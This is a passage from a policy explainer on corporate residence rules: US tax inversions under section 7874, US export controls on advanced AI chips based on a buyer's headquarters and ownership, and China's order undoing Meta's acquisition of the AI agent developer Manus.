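Two years on each side is a short period, and many things besides tax affect mergers. Lyon also notes a nearly opposite result from 2020, when Harald Amberger and Leslie Robinson found that the chance that an American company was the buyer of a foreign one fell from about 21% to 16% or 17% after the law. They counted every deal equally, while Lyon added up dollars, so a few very large purchases could account for much of the difference.

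Lyon's figures also give some support to the look-through rules, because if inversions were already such a small part of the total in 2016 and 2017, the new law had few left to stop.

Companies that came back are better evidence for the effect of the 2017 law, because the rules against inversions made leaving harder but gave companies no reason to return. The drug maker Mylan moved to the Netherlands in 2015. Levine recounts that its chief executive at the time, Heather Bresch, defended the move as necessary to stay competitive. In 2019 Mylan agreed to merge with a division of Pfizer and make the new company American. Mylan's board said that the drawbacks of being taxed in the United States had "been reduced as a result of recent U.S. tax reform legislation".

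Lyon's other large example is weaker. AbbVie, which had paid $1.6 billion to abandon its own inversion, agreed in 2019 to buy Allergan, Pfizer's former merger partner, and kept the combined company American. But AbbVie paid mostly in cash and its shareholders kept more than 80% of the combined company, so section 7874 would have treated a foreign parent as American anyway.

The timing suggests that the Treasury's rules stopped the big inversions of 2014 to 2016, and that the 2017 law then made companies less eager to try again. Nobody knows how many would have tried if Congress had left the corporate tax rate at 35%.

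### Foreign takeovers

Section 7874 does not stop a foreign company from buying an American one. If a foreign company worth 300 buys Acme, worth 100, Acme's old shareholders own 25% of the buyer if it pays in stock and none of it if it pays in cash. Either way, the American business ends up with a foreign parent and most of the tax benefits of an inversion.

Some companies that the Treasury discouraged from inverting left through foreign takeovers instead. The Congressional Budget Office found that foreign companies bought three of the six U.S. companies that canceled inversions in 2014. Salix, for example, dropped its merger with the Italian company Cosmo that autumn and then sold itself to Valeant, a Canadian drug maker.

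This may have been worse for the United States. An inversion moves a company abroad on paper, but the same executives usually go on running the business from the same American offices. The Congressional Budget Office notes that a takeover is more likely to move real activity abroad, because Americans lose control of the company. A rule that blocks inversions can therefore encourage the movement of real activity abroad.

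### Companies founded abroad

Desai and Dharmapala (2010), in *Do Strong Fences Make Strong Neighbors?*, warned that entrepreneurs, managers and investors could get around "strong fences" built to protect the American tax base. A founder who expects large foreign profits can avoid section 7874 by incorporating abroad from the start. Bresch made a similar point in 2014, asking of the next Facebook, "why would you ever start that company here in the United States?"

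Very few founders did what she expected. Morse and Allen (2013), in *Tax Haven Incorporation for U.S. Firms*, studied companies that went public in the United States between 1997 and 2010. Of the 918 multinationals headquartered in the United States, only 27, or 3%, had incorporated in a tax haven. Other researchers had noticed that a growing share of newly listed companies were incorporated in tax havens. Morse and Allen show that companies headquartered in China caused the increase.

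Morse offers several reasons why founders stayed. A new company usually has little foreign profit to protect, and if it succeeds, it can lower its tax bill in other ways. Incorporating in Delaware is cheap and familiar to lawyers and venture capital investors, while a foreign structure costs money that a start-up would rather spend on its product. Founders also did not seem to worry that Congress might later raise taxes on American multinationals, perhaps because they trusted large companies to lobby against an increase.

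Most of the exceptions were in a few industries. Insurers that cover American risks chose Bermuda for its favorable tax treatment, shipping companies had tax and legal reasons to go abroad, and online gambling companies wanted to avoid American regulation. Several of the others were backed by wealthy individuals, private equity firms or a large corporation that could afford a custom structure. Many AI start-ups also have rich backers, so legal fees would not deter them.

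Morse and Allen's figures end in 2010 and cover only companies that went public in the United States, so they leave out start-ups that stayed private, were acquired or listed elsewhere. Still, the gap in section 7874 seems to have mattered much less in practice than in theory, at least while the benefits of incorporating abroad were modest.

### A 50% threshold and a test of management

Several proposals to make section 7874 stricter never became law. The Obama administration asked Congress in three successive budgets to treat the foreign parent as American whenever the old shareholders own more than 50% of it, and to drop the milder treatment that starts at 60%. Members of Congress introduced bills with the same threshold, and the Biden administration proposed it again in 2021.

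Under a 50% threshold, an American company worth 100 would need a foreign partner worth at least 100, instead of a little more than 25. Pfizer's merger with Allergan would have failed this test because Pfizer's shareholders would have held 56% of the combined company, and the Treasury would not have needed its 36-month rule to stop it. But companies could still merge as equals. In 2016 the American oil services company FMC Technologies agreed to combine with the French company Technip under a British parent, with each side's shareholders holding about half. The American gas supplier Praxair agreed to a similar merger with Linde of Germany.

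Many of the same bills would also treat a merged company as American if it were managed and controlled primarily in the United States. A 2018 bill from Representative Lloyd Doggett and Senator Sheldon Whitehouse would apply this test to foreign companies in general. It would cover a start-up that incorporated in Bermuda but had its executives in California, and the size of a merger partner would no longer matter.

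Companies might respond by sending their executives abroad, and the country would then lose jobs as well as tax revenue. *Home-country Effects of Corporate Inversions*, a law review article, argues that companies are unlikely to move many managers or assets even under such a test. Aon's move only partly supports this, since the few managers it sent to London might have been enough to pass the test.

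In *Defending Worldwide Taxation With A Shareholder-Based Definition Of Corporate Residence*, Fleming, Peroni and Shay (2016) propose instead to base a company's residence on who owns its shares. A company can change its charter far more easily than its shareholders, so this would remove most of the incentive to invert. The rule could also apply to a company founded abroad by Americans. But the shares of a large public company change hands every day, often through funds and brokers, and its residence might change with them.

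Some of these bills would also have raised taxes on American multinationals. Marples and Gravelle warn that such increases might require stricter rules against inversions, since higher taxes would make a foreign parent more valuable again.

### The case for repeal or an exit tax

Other critics think the United States should make it easier for companies to leave. Levine's 2022 paper compares section 7874 to the hotel in the Eagles' "Hotel California", whose guests can check out but never leave. A company that fails the 80% test likewise stays American for tax purposes.

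The rule can also apply to mergers that have little to do with tax. Skinner, in *Cross-border Mergers in the 2020s*, a guide from the law firm Fenwick, says the IRS has been willing to issue favorable rulings on section 7874 when a deal is "not an inversion in spirit". That helps companies with the money to request a ruling and the time to wait for it. It also suggests that the calculation alone gives the wrong result fairly often.

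Levine sets out four possible reforms:

- Replace the ownership test with a management-and-control test.
- Apply section 7874 only to groups that are not subject to the new international minimum tax.
- Repeal the 80% rule, but tax companies more heavily on property they transfer out of the American group.
- Repeal section 7874 entirely and charge companies an exit tax when they leave.

Wealthy people who give up American citizenship owe tax as if they had sold everything they own, and the exit tax would apply similar rules to companies that leave. Suppose Acme's assets cost it $300 million and are now worth $1 billion. When it left, Acme would owe 21% of the $700 million gain, or $147 million, and the United States would then treat Acme's parent company as foreign.

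Such a tax would collect what the company owes on the value it built up as an American business, without requiring officials to judge its motives or count its shareholders. But officials would have to value patents, brands and software that nobody has sold, and a growing company might be worth far more a few years later. The company would also need cash to pay the tax without having sold anything. Canada's 25% departure tax shows that a country can run such a system, and many European countries also have exit taxes.

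### Rates and minimum taxes in 2026

The federal corporate rate is still 21%. Britain was cutting its rate to 20% when American companies were moving there, but raised it to 25% in 2023. In July 2025 Congress raised the American minimum tax on foreign profits to 12.6%, starting in 2026, and ended the exemption for a return on buildings and equipment. It also let companies subtract 90% of their foreign tax from what they owe, instead of 80%. In the Irish example, the parent now owes $12.60 less $11.25, or $1.35.

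The countries that used to attract inversions have also changed their tax rules. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a 15% minimum tax for groups with at least €750 million in annual revenue. If a subsidiary pays less than 15%, its parent's country can generally collect the difference. Even Bermuda introduced a 15% corporate tax for such groups in 2025. If Acme's group is large enough, its Bermuda parent would owe $6 on the $40 of interest it receives. The group would then keep 30 cents of the $6.30 Acme saves in U.S. tax that year, before any withholding tax.

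Agreements of this kind may also prevent the shift of capital abroad that can follow when a country acts alone. *Tax Rules and Capital Reallocation* found that multinationals moved capital abroad in response to limits on interest deductions, but that this stopped when countries around the world adopted the limits together.

In January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with an American parent from the rules that let one country top up the tax on profits earned in another, because the United States has its own minimum tax. These groups still pay any minimum tax that a country charges on profits earned there. A large American group that inverted would lose this exemption, so a foreign parent may now be a disadvantage for some companies. Groups below the revenue threshold could still save tax by moving.

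Some recent moves have been toward the United States. Ferguson, a plumbing supplier that did nearly all its business there, replaced its British-based parent with a Delaware company in August 2024, largely to attract American investors. American companies still come under foreign parents through mergers. In July 2024 the packaging company WestRock, based in Atlanta, combined with Smurfit Kappa of Ireland under an Irish parent. WestRock's shareholders received just under half of the new company, which would have put the deal below even a 50% threshold.

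## US chip controls that follow the parent company

American export law also has look-through rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of most export controls, uses these rules to decide who may buy the advanced chips that train and run AI models.

BIS has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022. Most are made in Taiwan, but BIS can still regulate their sale under the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to goods made abroad with controlled US technology or equipment. A chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia may therefore need a US licence.

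### The headquarters test

At first, whether chips needed an export licence depended mainly on where they were going. A Chinese company that could not bring them into Shanghai could set up a subsidiary in Malaysia and have them delivered there.

In November 2023 BIS added a test based on the buyer's nationality. A seller now needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5. That group covers countries under an American arms embargo, including China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

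Suppose a Chinese AI developer owns a holding company in Singapore, which owns a data-centre company in Malaysia. Even if the Malaysian company has local managers and its own head office in Kuala Lumpur, Nvidia needs a licence to sell it advanced chips. The licence is required because the company at the top of the chain has its headquarters in China, however many companies are in between.

A test based on the place of incorporation would have missed some of the most obvious buyers. The parent companies of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are run from China but incorporated in the Cayman Islands, so all three would count as Cayman companies under the ordinary American tax test.

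### A year of confusion

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and a control on some model weights. BIS also moved the headquarters test for the more powerful class of chips into that system. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

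According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, sellers could no longer be sure whether the headquarters test still applied to those chips. The test predated the AI Diffusion Rule but was now part of a provision that BIS had told its officials not to enforce.

Some Chinese AI companies reportedly used the opportunity to buy chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* cites a South China Morning Post report in which one source put the total in the hundreds of thousands of chips. That figure is little more than a guess, and NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* describes the number as unclear. Tom's Hardware suggests that such purchases could explain a 366% rise in AI chip shipments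 to Malaysia. But companies from other countries were building data centres there too, so the rise doesn't show how many chips went to Chinese buyers.

### The guidance of May 2026

On May 31, 2026, BIS clarified in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that sellers still needed a licence for any buyer with a Chinese headquarters or a Chinese ultimate parent, wherever the buyer was located. The decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule covered only the requirements that the rule had added.

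Quartz (2026) reports that a BIS spokesperson told reporters the requirements had "been in place since 2023". On that view, there had never been a loophole, and companies that sold chips to Chinese subsidiaries without a licence had broken the law. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* notes that the guidance directed companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations, which may mean that BIS planned to examine past sales more closely.

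BIS treated the buyers more leniently, letting "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using and servicing the chips they already had until further notice. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the guidance does not define the term. Congress made a similar choice in 2004, when it let Tyco and other companies that had already inverted keep their foreign status.

The restored test was stricter for sellers than the original. In 2023 a seller needed a licence only if it had "knowledge" that the chips were going to a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent. According to Hogan Lovells, the provision now containing the test had no such condition, so a seller could break the law without knowing who owned its customer.

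A company that needs a licence may still get one. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved some applications for chip sales to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

The guidance does not define "headquartered" either. A company's headquarters is ordinarily where its top managers work, which would make the test similar to the British test of management and control. But a company may have its chief executive in Singapore and most of its engineers in Beijing, and hold its board meetings by video. A chip seller has to work out where such a company is headquartered before shipping its order.

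### The 50% Affiliates Rule

The headquarters test covers advanced chips. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and organisations that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Sellers need a licence to send anyone on the list a much wider range of American goods and technology. Until 2025, a listing covered a company's branches but not its subsidiaries, which are legally separate companies, so a listed company could set up a new subsidiary and buy through it until BIS found and listed that one too.

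BIS tried to end this pattern with the Affiliates Rule, which took effect on September 29, 2025. The rule extended the restrictions on listed companies to any foreign company in which they owned at least 50% (Federal Register, 2025). BIS borrowed the threshold from the Treasury's financial sanctions, partly because many exporters already checked their customers' owners under that system.

BIS adds together the stakes of different listed owners. In its example, listed company A owns 35% of company C, and listed company B owns 15%. Together they own 50%, so C is restricted. If A and B face different licensing rules, the stricter set applies to C.

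The count then starts again at the next level. C is now a restricted company, so its whole stake in another company counts, even though A and B own only half of C. If C owns 50% of company D, D is restricted as well. Suppose D in turn owns 50% of a further company, E:

| Company | Owned by | Restricted share | Result | What A and B own indirectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A (35%) and B (15%) | 50% | Restricted | 50% |
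| D | C (50%) and outside investors | 50% | Restricted | 25% |
| E | D (50%) and outside investors | 50% | Restricted | 12.5% |

Multiplying the percentages down the chain would have exempted D and E. Because the count restarts at each level, a listed company can't exempt its subsidiaries by bringing in outside investors at every level, as long as each company owns at least half of the next.

But suppose A owns 49% of another company, F, and F owns all of company G. F is not restricted, because 49% is below the threshold, and so G is not restricted either. A's indirect stake in G is 49%, almost four times what A and B together hold in E. The rule can therefore exempt a company in which a listed owner has a much larger stake.

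### Control without ownership

A might also control F without a majority of its shares, because it could appoint most of F's directors or the other shareholders might follow its instructions. According to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks, the Affiliates Rule applies to ownership, not control. The rule also extends restrictions only from owners to the companies they own, so if F were on the Entity List and its parent were not, the parent would stay unrestricted.

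BIS did give control some weight. Under the rule, a large minority stake or shared board members are a "red flag" that requires the seller to investigate further before shipping. BIS can also put a company like F on the Entity List by name, but then it has to deal with companies one at a time, as it did before the rule.

Ownership is still easier to check than control, and under export law private sellers have to check first. A chip distributor usually can't demand the minutes and emails that a tax agency can use to find out who really runs a company. Even ownership can be hard to establish in countries where companies don't publish their shareholders. If a seller knows that a listed company owns part of its customer but can't determine the percentage, it must find out or apply for a licence, unless an exception covers the sale. A seller that gets this wrong can be liable even if the mistake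 was honest.

### Suspended in a trade deal

The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks before the United States suspended it for a year. The United States announced the suspension on October 30, 2025, after trade talks with China. In return, China suspended, also for a year, its new export controls on rare earths, which are metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*). The US suspension also covered subsidiaries of listed companies from countries that had no part in the deal.

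The notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the rule from November 10, 2025 to November 9, 2026 and provided for it to return automatically the next day. BIS estimated that companies would file 245 fewer licence applications during the year. This figure understates the concession because it leaves out the cost of checking customers' owners and the sales that companies would have abandoned without applying.

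A few days before the rule was due to return, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed its return to January 10, 2027. China matched this on November 9 by extending its suspension of export controls on 16 American companies and organisations by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

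The suspension leaves the headquarters test for chips in place. As of December 2026, a seller still needs a licence to send advanced chips to the Malaysian subsidiary of a listed Chinese company. The seller may be able to sell that subsidiary less sensitive American equipment without a licence, but would need one to sell it to the parent. If the subsidiary is only a front for its parent, the unlicensed sale would probably still be illegal, as Kharon notes.

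BIS called the rule necessary for national security in September 2025, but the US government gave it up in a negotiation with China a month later. China had a strong reason to bargain because the rule applied to many Chinese companies, while foreign governments had less reason to bargain over section 7874 because it restricts American companies.

### Renting chips

A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips through a subsidiary could still rent them from someone else. In a 2009 opinion, BIS concluded that export controls did not cover selling computing power over a network, and it repeated this view in 2014. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that data centres could therefore serve customers in countries to which shipping the chips would have required a licence.

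The government changed its policy in November 2026. BIS issued the new rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text, according to BIS (2026).

The rule regulates the chips inside the data centre rather than treating the rental of computing power as an export. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent. If a data centre starts serving such customers later, its owner or operator then needs a licence, even if the original sale was legal.

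The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on how many calculations a chip can do each second and how precise they are. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model introduced in 2022. A Malaysian operator that rented 600 H100s in one data centre to a Chinese developer would stay below the limit. If it rented the developer another 400 in a second data centre and connected the two centres so that they worked as one, the total would be about 15.8 million and the rule would apply.

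The developer might instead rent 600 chips from each of several unrelated operators. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule adds up computing power only within one data centre or across linked ones, so this arrangement may be legal. It would be much less useful for training a large model, which requires the chips to exchange data constantly, but it might work well enough for running a model the developer has already trained.

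Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one may face restrictions on future chip purchases. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products or videos on shopping sites and social media. BIS considered them less of a security threat, but operators will have to know what their customers are running.

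The rule also uses the headquarters test to favour American companies. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. They don't need one if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and they report the sale. The rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its entry for model weights.

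### AI services sold in Singapore

A Chinese company may not need to rent chips if it can use an American model that somebody else runs. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times investigation in which both companies confirmed that they supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The sales were legal, although the Pentagon lists all three parent companies among firms it accuses of ties to the Chinese military.

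If a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba had ordered advanced chips, the seller would have needed a licence under the headquarters test. The subsidiary could have paid to use an advanced model without anyone needing a licence, because it would have received neither chips nor weights. According to Wiley, BIS has long held that there is no export when a foreign customer uses software on an American server without downloading it. The nationality of the customer's parent is then irrelevant, because there is no export to license.

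The November rule covers "indirect" access to computing power, so it might apply to some of these services. But if OpenAI or Google runs the model in an American data centre, no chips go abroad, and the rule appears not to apply. Even in a foreign data centre, it isn't obvious how an operator should measure one customer's share of chips that thousands of customers use.

### Foreign buyers and American companies that leave

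These export rules restrict foreign companies' access to American technology, whereas section 7874 can keep an American company in the American tax system even after it comes under a foreign parent. A company's past is irrelevant under the headquarters test, so an American AI developer that moved its headquarters and ultimate parent to London would count as British, even if it had the same shareholders. It could still buy advanced chips for data centres in Britain.

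The developer would lose more by moving to Singapore. It would no longer have the exemption for companies with an American headquarters, and its suppliers would need a licence for every advanced chip they sent there. BIS apparently designed the exemption to help American companies expand abroad, but it also gives them a reason to keep their headquarters in the United States.

A developer that inverted only on paper might keep the exemption. Suppose it put a Bermuda company on top of the group, as Acme did, but left its managers in California. If BIS takes "headquartered" to mean where those managers work, the group would still qualify.

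## Manus: a Chinese AI developer moves to Singapore

In 2025 the AI developer Manus moved its headquarters and most of its staff from China to Singapore, and in December it sold itself to the American company Meta. Manus had moved much more of its business than the American companies that set up a parent in Bermuda, but the Chinese government still treated the sale as a foreign takeover of a Chinese business. In April 2026 it ordered Manus and Meta to undo the sale.

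Manus makes an AI agent, a program that uses AI models to carry out whole tasks, such as researching a market or booking a trip, with little human help. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) describes the company's main technology as algorithms, system design and methods of coordinating several models. The dispute was over who could own the company and its technology, and did not involve a control on model weights.

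### From Beijing to Singapore

Manus's founder, Xiao Hong, started his first software company in Wuhan around 2015. In April 2022 he set up Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, whose engineers developed the early version of Manus. A Singapore company with almost the same name followed around 2023, before Manus was released to the public. Xiao still held 28% of the Beijing company in early 2025, according to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a legal analysis of the case.

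Manus released its agent in March 2025 and quickly became famous. Within weeks Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment that reportedly valued Manus at about $500 million. The US Treasury then began to ask whether the investment broke US limits on funding Chinese AI. Axios' *China may crack down on "Singapore-washed" tech companies* cites a source who said Benchmark invested on the understanding that Manus's roughly 100 employees in China would move.

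*The Manus Case and Cross-border Tech Control* (Yan, 2026) reports that the company moved its headquarters in July and cut its team in China from 120 people to 40. It also reportedly deleted its Chinese social media accounts and blocked Chinese visitors from its website. By December it had more than $100 million in annual subscription revenue and 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco.

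American rules on investment and chips gave Manus one reason to leave China, and Chinese regulation gave it another. By becoming a Singaporean company, it might hope to escape both.

### Meta's purchase and the founders' recall

Meta announced the purchase on December 29, 2025. Press estimates of the price ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. A Meta spokesperson said there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI" and that Manus would stop operating in China, according to Fortune's *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’* (2025). Yan reports that neither company notified the Chinese authorities.

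On January 8, 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would investigate whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with laws on export control, technology import and export, and overseas investment (China Daily's *China's commerce ministry comments on investigation of Meta's acquisition of Manus* (2026)). Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal* cites a Financial Times report that officials were also assessing whether Manus had needed an export licence for its earlier move of staff and technology to Singapore. Geopolitechs thought China might decide not to punish Manus, because the company seemed to have left China completely.

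In March the authorities called Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing for meetings and then kept them from leaving the country. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that their former employees kept working in Meta's Singapore office. The legal status of the travel restriction is unclear. Chambers notes that the Wall Street Journal described it as guidance rather than a formal ban. A foreign ministry spokesperson said he was unaware of any ban, according to a headline in *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026), from the Chinese business publication Caixin.

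### An order without reasons

The order came on April 27 from the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks, which is part of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency. The one-sentence order prohibited the foreign acquisition of the Manus "project" and required the parties to cancel the deal. It did not name Meta, as OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) points out. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) says China had never before used its 2021 security review rules to reverse a completed deal.

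Chambers sets out how those rules could reach a purchase of a Singaporean company by an American one:

1. Chinese law defines foreign investment as investment in China that a foreigner makes "directly or indirectly".
2. The security review covers investments that give a foreigner actual control of a business in certain fields, including important information technology and "key technologies". A stake below 50% can be enough if it brings real influence over the company's decisions.
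3. If officials find a risk to national security, they can prohibit the investment. If the parties have already completed it, officials can make them dispose of the shares or assets and restore the earlier situation.

It is hard to explain why Meta's purchase counted as an investment in China. Chambers suggests that officials saw Manus as one continuing project, with the same product, technology and team before and after the move. On this view, China had authority because the project began there, and Meta's purchase triggered the review because it would have put an American company in control. Chambers admits that this is a reconstruction of the officials' reasoning. The order doesn't define "the project", which could mean the Singapore company's shares, the technology, whatever business remained in China, or all of these.

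The April order did not mention the export and overseas investment laws the commerce ministry listed in January. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) suggests a practical reason. China's list of restricted technologies had no specific entry for AI agents or large language models, while the security review uses broad categories and does not require officials to identify a listed technology. Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) partly disagrees, saying that an entry on personalised recommendations probably covered Manus. Morgan Lewis considers that entry a poor fit for an agent because it was written for recommendation algorithms. Even if Withers is right, O'Melveny notes that the export and data rules would not have allowed the government to reverse a change of ownership.

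The government also left open whether the move to Singapore had been legal. Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn't over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026) says Manus reportedly had Beijing's approval to move, while Yan mentions allegations that it transferred intellectual property to Singapore without the proper approvals. If Manus broke the rules when it left, a more careful company might avoid the same outcome. But if Manus had permission, then China let a company leave and still claimed the power to decide who could buy it.

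Manus and Meta could not appeal to a Chinese court, because Chinese law makes security review decisions final. American business groups, by contrast, sued over the Treasury's 36-month rule and won. ByteDance, the Chinese-run parent of TikTok, is a closer comparison. In 2020 the US government ordered it to give up TikTok's American business, although ByteDance was incorporated in the Cayman Islands and had bought the business's predecessor three years earlier. ByteDance later challenged a 2024 law that forced a sale and lost in the Supreme Court, but it received a reasoned judgment and kept 19.9% of the joint venture that took over the business.

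### Why Meta obeyed

The United States can enforce section 7874 fairly easily because an inverted company usually leaves a large business in the country, which the government can tax. Manus had removed most of its business from China, and its buyer, Meta, was in California. *China would not let Meta keep Manus* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Meta nevertheless chose not to contest China's order.

The written penalties probably had little to do with the reversal of the sale. Withers says the security review rules set no specific penalty for failing to report a deal, which is why many investors had not bothered to report theirs. According to Zhou, a company that ignores a decision may face sanctions on its credit record. Singapore's government also had no reason of its own to reverse the sale, since it said no local law had been broken, according to a July headline in Caixin.

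Facebook and Instagram are banned in China, but Semafor estimates that Meta earns billions of dollars a year from advertisers there. Losing that revenue for even one year could have cost Meta more than it paid for Manus.

Xiao and Ji were in China and could not leave, and Axios points out that many employees had relatives there. A source familiar with the deal told Axios that "you don't personally need to be in China" for the government to have leverage over you. Several investors who had sold their shares to Meta were also in China, including the technology company Tencent and the venture capital firms HSG and ZhenFund. Their cooperation made it much easier to return Manus to its former owners.

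It's impossible to say which of these pressures mattered most, because they all pushed in the same direction. But the order seems to have worked mainly because the people and companies involved still depended on China. Morgan Lewis argues more generally that such an order is harder to enforce when the founders and the buyer have fewer ties to China. If the founders had stayed in Singapore with their families, and the buyer had earned nothing in China, Beijing might have been unable to reverse the sale.

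### Giving the company back

By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). The same month, *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that HSG, ZhenFund and Tencent planned to buy Manus back for $2 billion. Caixin later reported, citing people in the market, that they had done so.

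Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026), published on August 11, told some users that the company had to delete the data they had generated since Meta's purchase. They could back it up first and restore it after the deletion on August 23 and 24. Manus resumed independent operations on September 1, with its founders in charge. In October it announced more than $500 million in new funding, led by the investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, and said it would hire in China and abroad (China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026)).

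So the government reversed the ownership of an AI company eight months after its sale. It is less clear that anyone could undo the integration of the two companies. Manus's employees had worked inside Meta for months, and Chambers doubts that companies can fully delete data they have shared or separate teams and systems they have merged. Meta's engineers may still know a good deal about how Manus built its agent.

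The company may also end up with closer legal ties to China than it had before the sale. According to The Business Times, it was considering restructuring as a joint venture incorporated in China. If it also moved its headquarters or ultimate parent company there, suppliers would need an American licence to sell it advanced chips anywhere in the world.

### Manus under the owner, activity and manager tests

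The tests that tax authorities use would have given different answers about Manus in December 2025, just before Meta bought it.

| Test | Facts about Manus | Likely nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Owners before and after the move | Mostly the same founders and investors | Chinese |
| Business activity | Most staff in Singapore, customers in many countries | Singaporean by staff, doubtful by income |
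| Management and control | Founders and headquarters in Singapore | Singaporean |
| Origin of the technology | Engineers in China built the first version | Chinese |

Applying section 7874's ownership test to Manus takes some guesswork. At the reported valuation, Benchmark's round would have bought roughly 15% of the company, leaving about 85% with the earlier owners, which is above the test's 80% threshold. If the offshore company took over the Beijing company's technology and had the same owners, a Chinese version of the rule would have treated it as Chinese for tax purposes. But it would not have stopped Meta from buying the company afterwards, because section 7874 doesn't block foreign takeovers.

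Under the American activity test, Manus would have needed 25% of its staff, pay, assets and income in Singapore. It could probably have met the staff and pay measures, although the Treasury doesn't count employees whom a company moves mainly to pass the test. The income measure would have been harder to meet, because Manus sold subscriptions around the world and was unlikely to have earned a quarter of its revenue in a country of about six million people. An AI company that sells online could fail this test in almost any country, even if it moved all its engineers there.

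The management test gives a clear answer for 2025 but a strange one for 2026, because once the founders were confined to China, any decisions they made for Manus were made there. A country that can keep executives from leaving could therefore help create the evidence that their company is managed there.

China apparently relied on the origin of the technology. According to Morgan Lewis, the factors that seem to have mattered were where Manus developed its technology, where its engineers gained their expertise, and how the intellectual property left the Chinese company. An origin test is very hard to avoid because a developer can replace its shareholders and move its managers, but it can't change where it first built its product. A company also has no obvious way to stop being Chinese under this test, since the government has not said how much later work abroad would outweigh the early work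 in China.

### Whether "Singapore-washing" still works

Critics use the term "Singapore-washing" for moving a Chinese company to Singapore to make it look less Chinese. Many lawyers concluded from the Manus order that such a move no longer protects a company from Beijing. The law firm O'Melveny advises clients to assume that any AI business with Chinese origins may remain within reach of Chinese regulators, wherever it is now based.

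Moving may not satisfy the United States either. Morgan Lewis points out that a company in Manus's position could once argue that it was no longer Chinese under American investment rules. China has given American officials a reason to reject that argument by claiming authority over such companies. A founder could therefore give up the Chinese market and still face restrictions from both governments.

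Semafor's Grady, however, reports a simpler explanation from some analysts and executives, who think Manus and Meta handled the deal badly. Manus left China almost immediately after the US Treasury began asking questions, and agreed to sell itself to Meta less than six months later. Grace Shao, an analyst of Chinese AI, told Semafor that companies normally treat a move to Singapore as a long-term change in how they operate, "not really intended to be a last minute step". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said anyone in the business would have known the risk of angering Beijing.

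Yan also considers Manus a likely outlier and notes that many other Chinese-linked AI and robotics companies have completed foreign mergers or listings without trouble. Chinese officials encouraged this view. The commerce ministry said in early April that it supported cross-border business that followed Chinese law, and Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, a commentary in state-linked media, argued that the order did not ban AI companies from going abroad.

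Semafor's reading fits the timing better. Beijing did nothing in public for five months after Manus moved, and acted only after an American company bought it. Beijing might well have left alone a Chinese developer that moved to Singapore and stayed independent. This freedom is fairly limited, though, because venture capital investors usually expect to sell their shares eventually, and an American technology company is often the richest buyer.

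### New rules on offshore parents

Chinese regulators were already discouraging offshore parent companies before the Manus order. Many Chinese technology companies use a "red-chip" structure, in which a foreign holding company, often in the Cayman Islands, owns the Chinese business and sells shares to investors. In March 2026 China's securities regulator confirmed that it had asked some companies to dismantle these structures before listing. According to Withers, one red-chip company reportedly received approval for a Hong Kong listing in the first quarter of 2026, compared with about 20 in a similar period of 2025.

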